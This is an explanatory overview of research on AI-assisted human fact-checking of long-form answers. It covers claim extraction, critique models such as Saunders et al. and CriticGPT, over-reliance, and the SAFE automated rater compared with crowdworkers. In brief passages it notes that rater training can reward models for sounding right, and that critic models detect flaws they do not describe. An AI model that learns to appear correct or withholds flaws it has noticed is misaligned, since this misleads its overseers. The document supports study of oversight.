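# AI assistance for human fact-checking of long-form answers

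## What it takes to check a long answer

AI-assisted fact-checking is the use of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, to help people judge whether a text is factually right. Much of the text that now needs judging comes from such models. A reader may want to know whether to believe an answer, or a company may pay raters to mark answers as accurate or inaccurate so that it can measure or train a model. The text is often a long-form answer, a reply of a paragraph or more that makes many separate factual claims. Few people could check all of those claims from memory, so they have to look things up, which takes time and money. A model can look things up too, but its help is useful only if people judge more accurately with it than without it.

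### Splitting an answer into claims

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot about the Tarnholt Bridge (which doesn't exist, and neither does anything else in this example) and gets this reply:

The Tarnholt Bridge opened in 1931 and carries the coast road over the River Venn. Its engineer, Ada Lindqvist, had already built two smaller bridges upstream. Its main span of 410 metres made it the longest suspension bridge in the country until 1958. A 2019 survey by the roads authority found no serious corrosion in its cables [1].

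The usual approach is to split such a text into claims, each of which a checker can find true or false on its own, and then to look for evidence on each. The first three sentences hold two claims apiece, the fourth holds one, and the last holds one claim and one opinion. That makes eight claims in five sentences. (Models can do the splitting as well, and a later section compares one such system with crowdworkers.)

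Splitting an answer into claims has no natural stopping point. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) give the example of the claim that California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban. It can be split into one claim per state, but it can also be split further, until one of the claims is that California exists. Their criteria for a good claim do not include how small it is, partly for this reason and partly because earlier work had not found that smaller claims consistently improve fact-checking.

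Checkers must also decide which statements to check before they look anything up, and the choice is not obvious. The guidelines of *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), a test set for automatic fact-checkers, exclude subjective opinions and common sense, such as the sun rising in the east. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a Google DeepMind study in which people checked single sentences from Gemini's answers, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues told raters to count an opinion as accurate if it was reasonable and widely held. The "loveliest crossing" would therefore be dropped under the first set of rules but rated under the second. When Metropolitansky and Larson had three annotators mark which of 6,490 sentences contained a factual claim, agreement in the first practice round was 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It rose to 0.72 in the final round, after the annotators had discussed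 their disagreements.

### Lost context and wrong details

Nobody can check the fourth sentence, "It lost that record in 1958", once it is cut out of the answer. In this simple case, replacing the pronouns with names fixes the problem. Jain and colleagues instead let raters see the full response around the sentence they had to judge. One of their example sentences, "These elements act as fertilizers for algae", means little until the reader learns that the elements are phosphorus and nitrogen.

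Claims that look complete but aren't are worse. Without the words "when it opened", the third sentence changes from a true statement about 1931 to a false one about today. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast on electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulations. If the claim is shortened to "John Smith supports government regulations", a checker may find that he opposes regulation of AI or healthcare and mark it false. A checker can also reach the right label from irrelevant evidence. For example, a checker might support "Miller has been described as an architect", cut from a sentence about the architect of Trump's immigration policies, with a page about a man who designs buildings.

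Claims that keep their context are longer, so one wrong detail can cause more correct material to be marked wrong. If the bridge's main span is really 401 metres and everything else in the answer is correct, checking claim by claim gives the answer seven out of eight, or 87.5%. Jain and colleagues counted a sentence as accurate only if every claim in it was, so the third sentence fails even though the bridge did hold the record, and the answer gets four out of five sentences right. Judged as a whole, the answer is inaccurate. Longer answers are less likely to pass this last test. If each of eight claims independently had a 95% chance of being right, the whole answer would be free of error only about 66% of the time.

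Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, try to reduce the trade-off by giving partial credit. They split the statement that France has 64.5 million people as of 2026, excluding its overseas departments, into three units, a core fact and two qualifiers. The score is the share of units that are supported. If only the year were wrong, the statement would score two thirds, whereas an all-or-nothing rule would give it zero. This seems fairer as a measure of the text, but it may be less useful to a reader who needed the detail that was wrong.

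### Evidence in hand and outside evidence

If the person had pasted the roads authority's survey into the chatbot and asked for a summary, checking the sentence about corrosion would mean reading the survey. The survey might be long and technical, but it would contain all the evidence needed, and a claim that wasn't in it would not be a faithful summary. Checking the claim about Lindqvist's earlier bridges requires searching for outside evidence, because nothing in the question or the answer can settle it. If the search finds nothing, the checker can't tell whether the claim is false or the search was poor.

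Citations sit somewhere between the two, since a link gives the checker a text to open, but they rarely cover every claim. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for deep research reports, the long, cited reports that a model writes after searching the web over many steps. In the paper's example, a sentence about laboratory solar cells passing 45% efficiency has a citation. The next sentence, which explains the gain by the layering of materials, relies on the same source but doesn't cite it. A later sentence says the panels can survive a Category 4 hurricane, and it has no source that a checker could recover. For sentences like the second, the paper's system finds the citation they depend on. It then tests whether the linked page supports each claim.

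That still tests only whether the cited source supports the claim, not whether the claim is true. The survey of the bridge might report no serious corrosion and be mistaken, or a later inspection might have overturned its finding. A true claim can also link to a page that never mentions it. Jain and colleagues warned their raters about the first problem, explaining that the quotations on screen were guaranteed to come from the web page but "might still be untrustworthy, insufficient, or irrelevant".

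### Forms of help, from search results to confidence scores

A model can help with any of this while revealing more or less of its own opinion. For the wrong span, the least leading help is to show the person only search results, with page titles, links and snippets about the bridge. It is slightly more leading for the model to select quotations, perhaps the line in an engineering register that gives 401 metres. Help that stops here is evidence-only assistance, in which the model finds evidence but doesn't state a conclusion. The model still influences the person through its choice of quotations, because the person doesn't see the ones it left out.

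A critique goes further by pointing out a specific flaw, such as a span that doesn't match the register. An explanation gives reasons why the claim is true or false, and usually includes a verdict, a label such as "inaccurate". In the most leading form of help, the model adds a confidence score, such as 95%, for how likely its verdict is to be right. This order is rough, because a blunt critique is effectively a verdict, and a verdict alone contains less that could persuade the person than one with three paragraphs of argument.

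More leading help can save work when the model is right, but it could mislead people when the model is wrong. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, points out that an explanation may be readable and persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its decision. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that people tend to take a polished style as a sign of reliability, and models by default write fluently and confidently whether or not they have the facts.

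### Over-reliance, under-reliance and complementarity

Researchers describe these failures by crossing whether the model was right with whether the person ended up right.

| | Person ends up right | Person ends up wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | The person used the help, or didn't need it | Under-reliance |
| **Model wrong** | The person resisted the error | Over-reliance |

Reliance here refers to what people do, not how much they say they trust the model. Stated trust is a poor guide to whether they follow the model at the right moments. Counting how often they follow it doesn't help much either. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) illustrates this with an example in which the model is right about two of three claims, and a person follows it on two and overrides it on one. If the override falls on the model's mistake,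 the person gets all three right. If it falls on a correct label, the person gets only one right (33.3%), though the rate of agreement is the same in both cases.

The table ignores what the person would have thought without help. Someone who already believed the 410 metres figure and then saw the model confirm it is counted as over-relying, although the model changed nothing. In many experiments, people therefore give a first label, see the model's advice, and then label again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that this design can measure reliance only where the person and the model initially disagreed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on many kinds of AI advice. Ten measured only final decisions, and ten used measures that also depend on the first decision.

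Jain and colleagues instead compared people who had help with people who had none. If unaided people mislabel 40 out of 100 sentences on which the model is wrong, and people with help mislabel 55 (invented numbers), all 55 would be over-reliance under the table's definition. Jain and colleagues would count only the extra 15, and only if the difference was statistically significant. For under-reliance, they kept the simple count of errors made when the model was right. Figures from different studies can't be compared without checking which definition each study used.

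The hope behind AI-assisted fact-checking is complementarity, where a person and a model together are more accurate than either alone. This is much harder to achieve than helping the person. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled over 100 experiments and found that combinations did worse on average than the better of the two partners, by 0.23 standard deviations. Combinations beat the better partner where people were better than the AI, and fell short where the AI was better. Most of those systems were older and non-generative, but the shortfall has so far persisted with newer models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but in studies that also tested the AI by itself, the combination fell short of the better partner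 by 0.35.

AI agents did the searching and data extraction for that second analysis, with only small human audits, and neither analysis is specifically about fact-checking. Still, two exploratory results from the second analysis are relevant to the forms of help. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, which is in some tension with the worries above. Dividing the work between person and AI was associated with better results on both comparisons, which gives some support to the idea that a model should search and a person should judge.

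### Gold labels

Whether an answer counts as right or wrong in an experiment depends on the gold label, the label that researchers treat as correct when they score everyone else's. Jain and colleagues used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies of late 2023 and early 2024. Three raters specially trained in fact-verification labelled each sentence, and the majority label became the gold label. The team discarded any sentence that even one rater thought needed no assessment, then checked some of the remaining labels and judged them very accurate.

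Accuracy in such a study is the share of labels that match the gold labels, which are the only reference. If 5 in 100 gold labels were wrong, a flawless checker would score 95%. A wrong gold label also puts people in the wrong cell of the table above, so a person who rightly follows a correct model is recorded as over-relying on a mistaken one. Ordinary raters in this study could label a sentence "unsupported" or "disputed", but the scoring counted both as "inaccurate". The gold raters also looked things up, but they were better trained and three of them checked each sentence. Jain and colleagues expect such labels to become harder to collect as models improve.

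Missed errors can affect more than the person reading the answer, because companies train models partly on people's ratings, which makes the kinds of answer people rate highly more likely. A rater who doesn't catch the error in the 410-metre figure may well prefer that answer to one that admits the exact span is uncertain, and training then rewards the model for sounding right. Jain and colleagues give this danger as a reason for their work, but their experiments measure how well raters label sentences, not how training on those labels affects a model.

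## Model-written critiques of summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a language model at OpenAI to write critiques of summaries, then measured whether people found more flaws when they had the critiques. Researchers had already proposed that AI systems could help people evaluate other AI systems, and this was one of the early tests of this idea on ordinary text.

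Using model-written critiques to check summaries depends on flaws being easier to confirm than to find. Someone reading a summary of a long article may not notice that it names the wrong ministry, but once a critique points out the error, they only need to reread a paragraph to confirm it. A critic that is often wrong could still be useful, as long as people can reject its bad suggestions quickly.

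### Training the critic

The task was topic-based summarization. A person or model reads a passage, such as a short story, Wikipedia article or news report, and answers a question about one aspect of it in a paragraph or less. One question was "What happened to Yafa in the winter of 1990?" A good answer is accurate and includes everything important about the topic.

The team trained GPT-3-style models to imitate people. Contractors first wrote over 6,000 questions and summaries on more than 2,000 passages. A model trained on these wrote new summaries, and contractors listed their flaws. Finally, contractors judged whether the model's own critiques were helpful. The final model could write a summary, predict whether a summary had flaws, write a critique, and score how helpful a critique was likely to be. Because one model learned all these tasks, the critiques drew on the same knowledge as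 the summaries.

### What people found with and without critiques

For the main experiment, the team chose passages of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens, very roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. Each question had three summaries. The model wrote one, and a contractor wrote the other two, an honest one and a misleading one with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Six evaluators who hadn't seen the passage each assessed one summary, so that every summary had one evaluator with critiques and one without.

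All participants had the full passage and were told to list as many flaws as they could, reading only as much of the text as they needed. Those given assistance also saw up to eight model-written critiques, sorted by the model's helpfulness score, and could click on one to adopt it as their own.

People given model-written critiques reported about 50% more flaws than people without them, with increases for all three kinds of summary. Most of the flaws they reported came from the critiques, and they edited only 15.3% of the critiques they adopted. For model-written summaries, they reported at least one flaw in 78% of cases, compared with 54% without critiques, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. They took about as long as people without critiques.

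These numbers alone can't show that people judged better, since the evaluators may have accepted whatever the model suggested. The misleading summaries are a stronger test because the contractor who wrote each one also recorded its intended flaw. That contractor then checked whether the evaluators had found the flaw and whether their other complaints were valid.

| Misleading summaries only | Without critiques | With critiques |
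|---|---|---|
| Evaluator found the intended flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid flaws reported per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of reported flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The best evidence in the study is the rise from 27% to 45% in how often people found the intended flaw, although people with critiques still missed it more than half the time. The share of valid reports hardly changed, but people reported more flaws overall, so invalid reports must have risen too, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary as calculated from the table.

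One of the misleading summaries described the duties of two public bodies in Azerbaijan. In the contractor's honest version, the Ministry of Internal Affairs prevents offences by "the police service and ministry staff", and the misleading version changed the police service to judges. The evaluator without help complained only that the summary left out some duties. The other evaluator saw and adopted a critique saying that the ministry "is not responsible for preventing criminal offenses by the judges and ministry staff". Both gave the summary 5 out of 7, so the ratings alone don't show that the critique made a difference.

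Other results are less encouraging for fact-checking. Most of the extra flaws were minor, and most concerned missing information. Reported inaccuracies rose only modestly. People also reported more flaws when they saw more critiques. In an earlier run, they reported 0.74 flaws per summary without critiques, 1.06 with four and 1.31 with eight.

The team had also asked evaluators to choose the better of two summaries, which is closer to what raters do when their judgements train a model. Human-written critiques made evaluators significantly more accurate, measured against the combined judgement of five people. Model-written critiques gave only a small improvement that could have been noise. The team dropped the comparison task because it needed too much labelling.

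### Flaws a model detects but doesn't describe

A critic is most useful if it describes every flaw it can detect. To test whether models do this, Saunders and colleagues compared a model's abilities to generate answers, discriminate between good and bad ones, and critique them.

Suppose the model writes two summaries of the same story. For generation, the researchers take one at random. For discrimination, they take the one the model predicts is less likely to have flaws. For critiquing, the model writes a critique of each summary, a person judges how valid and severe each critique is, and the researchers take the summary with the less serious problem. They can then measure how often people prefer the chosen summary to a random one from the pair, counting ties as half. Random choice scores 50%. A perfect chooser would score 75%, because half the time the random pick is the same summary, which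 counts as a tie. With *N* summaries, the ceiling is 1 − 1/(2*N*).

On summaries, the model's predictions led to better choices than its critiques did, and the gap didn't shrink in larger models. The models seemed able to detect flaws that their critiques didn't mention. Among the artificial tasks, predictions also did better on a logic puzzle, but critiques did better on addition and reading-comprehension questions. The shortfall on summaries is more notable because the comparison favors critiques, since a person filters out the invalid ones.

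The model did not necessarily have a specific objection that it failed to mention. The paper suggests that a model might recognize a contractor's writing style and predict flaws because that contractor's summaries often have them. Such a prediction could be right even if the model had not found any particular error. Either way, a lack of serious critiques gives a person checking a summary only weak evidence that the text is correct.

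Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. However, a gap remained between the models' ability to detect flaws and their ability to describe them.

### Critiques that reading can't settle

The critique about judges was easy to check because the evaluator had the passage. The task itself was also fairly easy. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that evaluating a summary takes only about ten minutes and calls this an important limitation. Saunders and colleagues caution that positive results on an easy task may not carry over to harder ones.

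One of the model's critiques said that a summary about Noël Oakeshott's family failed to mention her father's opposition to her marriage. The model gave this critique a high helpfulness score of 0.83, but the human judge marked it as unhelpful. Anyone with the article can check whether it mentions the father's opposition, but without it they would have to search for biographies, which might not settle the matter.

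The same problem would arise if a critic wrote that the invented Tarnholt Bridge has a main span of 401 metres, not 410. Without a register or another source, the reader has two conflicting numbers from models and no reason to prefer the second. The critique does at least identify which detail to look up. But the reader now has to search for evidence to reject a bad critique, so each false alarm takes much more work, and the reader may be tempted to accept the critique without checking it. The critique then works more like an explanation with a verdict, a form of help that a later section compares with source passages.

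The answer and the critique may also share a mistake. When a model summarizes a passage badly, it can catch the error by rereading the passage. But if a model has learned a false date and repeats it in an answer, it may well approve the date in its critique, unless it searches for evidence first. This is an inference from how the systems work, since the 2022 experiment didn't test outside facts.

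Saunders and colleagues tried adding quotes from the passage to the critiques, which saved people a little under a minute but didn't help them find more flaws. Highlighting the words shared by a critique and the passage saved almost as much time. Quotes from outside sources might help more, because finding the right page takes much of the effort.

### Finding more flaws and inventing more flaws

False alarms became a central issue in OpenAI's next critic, which reviewed code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model, on people's ratings of critiques, mostly critiques of code in which contractors had planted bugs. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, and models that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones.

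The team could adjust this trade-off when the critic was running. For each piece of code, they generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

*predicted quality + λ × number of passages commented on*

where λ is a number that they set. A larger λ favours longer critiques, which miss less but contain more nitpicks and invented bugs. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would lead to the best training data. To find out, they would have needed a separate round of data collection for each setting, which was too expensive.

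In the experiment reported in OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, contractors started with the critic's comments already filled in, and could keep, edit or delete them and add their own. They often deleted comments and less often added new ones. On naturally occurring bugs, their reviews were about as comprehensive as the critic's but had fewer invented bugs and nitpicks. People working alone invented the fewest bugs but missed more real ones. No setting of the critic alone matched the coverage and accuracy of the human-critic teams. Other contractors preferred the teams' reviews to those of people without help more than 60% of the time.

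This is encouraging, but these contractors could run the code and consult reference manuals, and their unassisted reviews took a median of around 50 minutes. Running the code often exposes an invented bug, but fact-checkers have no real equivalent for exposing an invented historical fact.

McAleese and colleagues also tested the critic on tasks other than code, using ChatGPT answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a contractor who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. Some contractors may also have agreed with critiques that were wrong.

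### Rechecking summaries that people had passed

If people miss flaws that a critic can find, some gold labels must be wrong. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* while building a test set for such hallucinations, which are statements that can't be verified against the text the model was supposed to use. They started with an existing dataset in which people had labelled summaries as consistent or inconsistent with their sources and explained the errors.

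The researchers first rewrote the old explanations as separate errors. They then prompted a model to suggest further errors, telling it to suggest too many rather than too few, and judged the suggestions themselves. The number of recorded errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131. Of the 500 summaries previously labelled consistent, 128 (about one in four) turned out to contain inconsistencies.

They also removed 181 examples because, even with both texts in front of them, they couldn't decide whether the model's suggestions were real errors. Only 284 of the 500 summaries kept the label "consistent" in the final test set, which suggests that 88 of the removed examples came from those 500. When two annotators labelled the same 150 examples, they agreed 88% of the time.

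It is hard to say how much of the gain came from the model, because no comparison group took a second look without it. The researchers were more expert than ordinary crowdworkers and might have found many of the same errors by looking again carefully on their own. The test set probably still contains errors that both the original annotators and the model missed.

A related risk is that reviewers accept a critique because it sounds confident. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) examined cases where models and human annotators disagreed about hallucinations in summaries. The reviewers who settled these disagreements mostly sided with the models, especially when the models gave detailed reasons and pointed to specific words. The paper interprets this as a sign that models notice subtle errors that people overlook. That seems plausible, but the reviewers could also have been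 swayed by persuasive reasoning, and we can't determine which explanation is right from how often they sided with the models.

The models' error reports needed review. Peisakhovsky and colleagues tested four large models from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best result, but about a third of the errors it reported were false, and it missed about a third of the real ones. In many of the false reports, the model claimed that a summary had left something out, even though the researchers had asked only about facts in the summary. When they gave GPT-4o only summaries that had errors, telling it so raised the share of errors it found from 51% to 55% but lowered the share of its reports that were correct from 77% to 70%.

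The errors models missed most often were true facts that weren't in the source. In one example, the source mentions only "an asteroid", but the summary correctly names it as Ryugu. When the researchers replaced true additions like this with false ones, GPT-4o caught 88.1% of the false ones. It seems to have judged partly from memory, though its task was only to compare the two texts. A reader checking whether the summary is true wouldn't object to "Ryugu", so a score on this test doesn't directly measure skill at fact-checking.

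### Newer critics and longer texts

Models have improved greatly since these experiments, but most of the 2025 and 2026 tests of critiques on long text concern scientific papers. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed criticisms that people and models had made of papers in Nature-family journals. In one case, they confirmed a model's finding that a paper had numbers in the wrong order, which produced a physiologically impossible value. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that, overall in this assessment, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correct, important and well-supported criticisms, against 48.2% for the top-rated human review, but its individual criticisms were less often correct.

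The share of errors that a critic finds varies widely between tests. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* describes a 2025 benchmark of 91 errors that authors had confirmed in their own published papers, on which no model found more than 21.1%. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Newer models may explain part of the difference, but planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions of information from a paper. Litvak didn't measure false positives, so the score of 71 doesn't show how many wrong criticisms a reader would have to reject.

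*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) measured false flags by running AI reviewers on papers without planted errors and having a panel judge what they flagged. For most systems, fewer than one flag in ten was clearly false. Mathematical criticisms were false much more often, 30% of the time on astrophysics papers and 67% on machine-learning papers. Prompting for fewer flags didn't always make them more accurate. A more structured prompt cut GPT-5.5's flags on machine-learning papers from 131 to 69, but its false flags only fell from 12 to 9, so the false share rose from 9% to 13%.

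Some researchers now also use models to check the critiques. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), a second model re-examines each reported mistake and removes false alarms. *PremiseCheck* (2026) checks whether comments in peer reviews are right about the paper. A comment would be wrong, for example, if it said a comparison was missing when the paper reports it. Both systems can do much of this checking by reading the paper, as the evaluators of 2022 could by reading their passages.

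Few studies have yet tested whether critiques help people judge factual claims in long answers when the evidence has to come from elsewhere. A later section covers experts who reviewed an AI verifier's judgements on research reports, but the verifier gave them verdicts as well as criticism. *Confirmation bias* (2025) is perhaps the closest test. Its participants could search the web to check long answers from GPT-4, and one group also had research guidance written by GPT-4.

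## SAFE, an automated rater compared with crowdworkers

A critic leaves the final judgement to a person, but an automated factuality rater splits the answer into claims, searches for evidence and labels each claim itself, and the person may see only the total score. In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers presented one such rater, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), and claimed that it outperformed human annotators. Those annotators had worked earlier, for a different project and under different rules, which matters a lot for the comparison.

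### FActScore's biographies

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three systems to write short biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT and ChatGPT wrote from memory, while PerplexityAI searched the web. InstructGPT then split each biography into atomic facts (short statements with one piece of information each), and human annotators revised the split. In ChatGPT's biographies, 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, which a single label per sentence would have hidden.

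A second group of people checked the facts against English Wikipedia. They marked a fact as irrelevant if it was clearly unrelated to the request, and otherwise as supported or not supported. A model's FActScore is the average share of supported facts in its answers, excluding requests it declined to answer. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people it wrote about became more obscure, and all three systems made more errors later in their answers.

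"Supported" here means only that Wikipedia backs the fact up. Min and colleagues chose this definition because sources can conflict. They also examined 30 of PerplexityAI's facts that raters had marked as not supported. In seven cases, the only evidence against the fact was that Wikipedia didn't mention it. One of these was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities, which may well be true. In another three, the raters were mistaken, typically because they had missed something that wasn't on the person's own page.

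Human checking cost $4 per biography, so the team also built an automatic version, which retrieves Wikipedia passages and prompts a model to judge whether each fact is true. For each of the three systems, the best variant came within two percentage points of the score from human checking. Scores can be this close even when individual labels are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. ChatGPT labelled individual facts more accurately than a smaller Llama model, but most of its errors were unsupported facts labelled as supported, so its overall score could be further from the human one. An accurate overall score is enough for ranking models, but a reader deciding whether to believe a particular date needs the label on that date to be correct.

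### How SAFE rates an answer

SAFE comes from Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*. They wanted to rate answers on many subjects, so they had GPT-4 write questions on 38 topics, a set called LongFact, and they replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. DailyAI names GPT-3.5-turbo as the model that did the rating. Take the sentence about the invented Tarnholt Bridge, "Its engineer, Ada Lindqvist, had already built two smaller bridges upstream":

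1. The model splits the sentence into facts, perhaps "Its engineer was Ada Lindqvist" and "She had already built two smaller bridges upstream".
2. It rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone. The second becomes "Ada Lindqvist built two smaller bridges on the River Venn before the Tarnholt Bridge".
3. It decides whether the fact is relevant to the question, and drops it if not.
4. It writes a Google query, reads the results and uses them to write the next query. When Metropolitansky and Larson replicated this step, they used five queries per claim and kept the top three results from each.
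5. It reasons about the results and labels the fact as supported or not supported.

### F1@K

A model can get a perfect FActScore by writing one safe sentence. Wei and colleagues therefore combined precision, the share of facts that are supported, with a rough measure of recall, meaning how much of what the reader wanted the answer provides. Nobody has a list of everything a good answer about a bridge should contain, so they replaced that list with a fixed number of supported facts, *K*. If an answer contains *T* facts and *S* of them are supported, then

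*P* = *S* / *T*

*R* = min(1, *S* / *K*)

*F1@K* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), or 0 if no fact is supported.

Suppose seven of the eight claims about the bridge are supported, and *K* is 10. Precision is 0.875, recall is 0.7 and the score is 0.78. A rambling answer with 12 supported facts out of 16 has a lower precision of 0.75, but its recall is 1, so it scores 0.86. If *K* is 5, both answers have full recall and the short one scores higher, at 0.93 to 0.86, so the ranking depends on the researcher's choice of *K*.

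Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, present a later rater that uses the same formula. They set *K* to the median number of claims in the answers from all the models they tested, which was 26 for biographies and 11 for prompts from shared ChatGPT conversations. The target therefore depends on how wordy the other models are. One version of GPT-3.5 wrote about 16 sentences per answer and averaged 56.0, while another wrote about nine and averaged 43.5, a lower score that Song and colleagues attribute to its shorter answers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) rejects the fixed *K* as a poor estimate of how many facts an answer should have, and reports the number of supported claims instead. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses the formula, with GPT-5 verifying the claims.

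The measure also barely reflects whether the supported facts were worth including. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retested five methods of training models to be more factual. When they removed claims irrelevant to the prompt, precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that gave long answers. The choice of *K*, the evidence source and the judge model each changed the scores more than any training method did. SAFE's relevance step is meant to remove irrelevant claims, but Song and colleagues found that it also removed claims that people could have checked.

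### The comparison with human raters

Wei and colleagues compared SAFE with people by reusing the human labels from FActScore, which covered 16,011 facts in 496 biographies. SAFE gave the same label as the human raters 72% of the time. Wei and colleagues then determined the correct labels for a random sample of 100 disagreements by searching the whole web themselves. According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact-checking*, SAFE was right in 76% of these disagreements and was about 20 times cheaper than the human raters.

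A sample of 100 is small, but the margin of error is only about eight points, so chance doesn't explain SAFE's lead. If the sample was typical, and if SAFE and the crowdworkers were right whenever they agreed, then SAFE labelled about 93% of all the facts correctly and the crowdworkers at most 79%. The second assumption is generous, because the test covered only disagreements and couldn't reveal false claims that both had accepted.

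The larger problem is that the human raters and SAFE used different sources. The raters had to say whether English Wikipedia supported a fact, while SAFE could use anything that Google found. Suppose that a newspaper reported Kang Ji-hwan's donations but Wikipedia didn't mention them. A rater who followed the instructions would have marked the fact as not supported, while SAFE could have found the newspaper report and marked it as supported. A researcher who then searched the web would have sided with SAFE, which would deserve credit for the better answer even though the rater had done the task correctly.

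The agreement between raters suggests that this mattered. Min and colleagues had two freelancers label the same facts for a tenth of the data, and the pairs agreed on 96% of InstructGPT's facts, 90% of ChatGPT's and 88% of PerplexityAI's. If a fifth of all human labels had been independent, careless mistakes, two people would have agreed only about two thirds of the time. So a second person would probably have given most of the labels that SAFE "corrected" too. Both people may have got some facts wrong because those facts were hard to check, but using the same rule and the same incomplete source would produce the same pattern.

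It also matters that the people who settled the disagreements had built SAFE. *DeepFact* (2026) used a better arrangement for a newer verifier, covered in a later section. Experts labelled 30 disputed claims blind, using search engines and language models, and agreed with the verifier on 28. This makes it more believable that a rater with good search can beat existing human labels, but it doesn't show how many of SAFE's 76 wins came from better judgement.

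### Crowdworkers and trained fact-checkers

VentureBeat quoted Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the field's claims, objecting that "superhuman" here might mean only "better than an underpaid crowd worker". The pay wasn't terrible, since Min and colleagues hired freelancers through Upwork at $15 to $25 an hour. But at those rates, $4 per biography buys 10 to 16 minutes of work, and a biography had 26 to 41 facts on average, which leaves roughly 15 to 40 seconds per fact. The experts who checked medical claims for *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) needed about six minutes per claim.

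Wei and colleagues didn't test trained fact-checkers, so their result can't show whether SAFE would outperform them. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) recommends that anyone comparing models with people report the number of annotators hired, their training and their guidelines, and publish the individual labels. Readers could then see what kind of annotators the model had outperformed.

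At least one test compares models with professional fact-checkers, a tougher standard than crowdworkers. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims. The models had to predict which of six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", PolitiFact's fact-checkers had given, and they struggled. But choosing among six ratings is harder and more subjective than deciding whether a source supports a birthplace.

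Experts are an imperfect standard too. The two medical experts agreed on only 69% of their labels for whether a fact in a model's conclusion was right, and a third doctor had to settle the rest. In *NewsBench* (2026), which tests AI news reporting, agreement between experts was only 0.39, on the same scale where Metropolitansky and Larson's annotators reached 0.72. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem, and reasonable people could disagree about whether the evidence covers "most".

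Fact-checkers then reviewed over 200 NewsBench claims that the AI judge had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of them, either the judge was right or the claim was meaningfully ambiguous. One such claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. The experts had evidently accepted some overstatements. But because the 60% includes ambiguous claims, the judge may have been right much less often. The review also covered only claims the judge had called false, so it can't show how many false claims the judge had called true.

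### Claims that come out of the splitting wrong

Any error in the first steps carries through to the verdict, however good the search is. Song and colleagues asked three people to compare the claims that SAFE and VeriScore extracted from the same texts, and they preferred SAFE's in just 26 of 360 judgements. SAFE had extracted "My grandpa assembled a TV", which nobody can check, and "3.2 is a number", which nobody needs to. It also produced a chain of four overlapping claims about a museum, starting with "Longwood House is a place". Claims like that last one will nearly always pass, so they raise an answer's precision without telling the reader anything. (Song and colleagues left out SAFE's relevance step to save time and money, and it might have removed some of these.)

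Metropolitansky and Larson found the same tendency when they ran SAFE's prompts with GPT-4o on answers from Microsoft Copilot. Their annotators had marked some sentences as containing no factual claims. SAFE correctly extracted nothing from only 6.5% of those sentences, compared with 88.3% for Claimify, their own system.

Claimify is also designed to handle ambiguous sentences. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies did both things or that each did only one. A system that has to split the sentence will choose one reading, and the search may then refute a claim the answer didn't make. Claimify first removes whatever can't be verified, then asks a model whether readers who saw the context would probably agree on the meaning. If so, it rewrites the sentence to make that meaning explicit and splits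 it. Otherwise, it discards the whole sentence.

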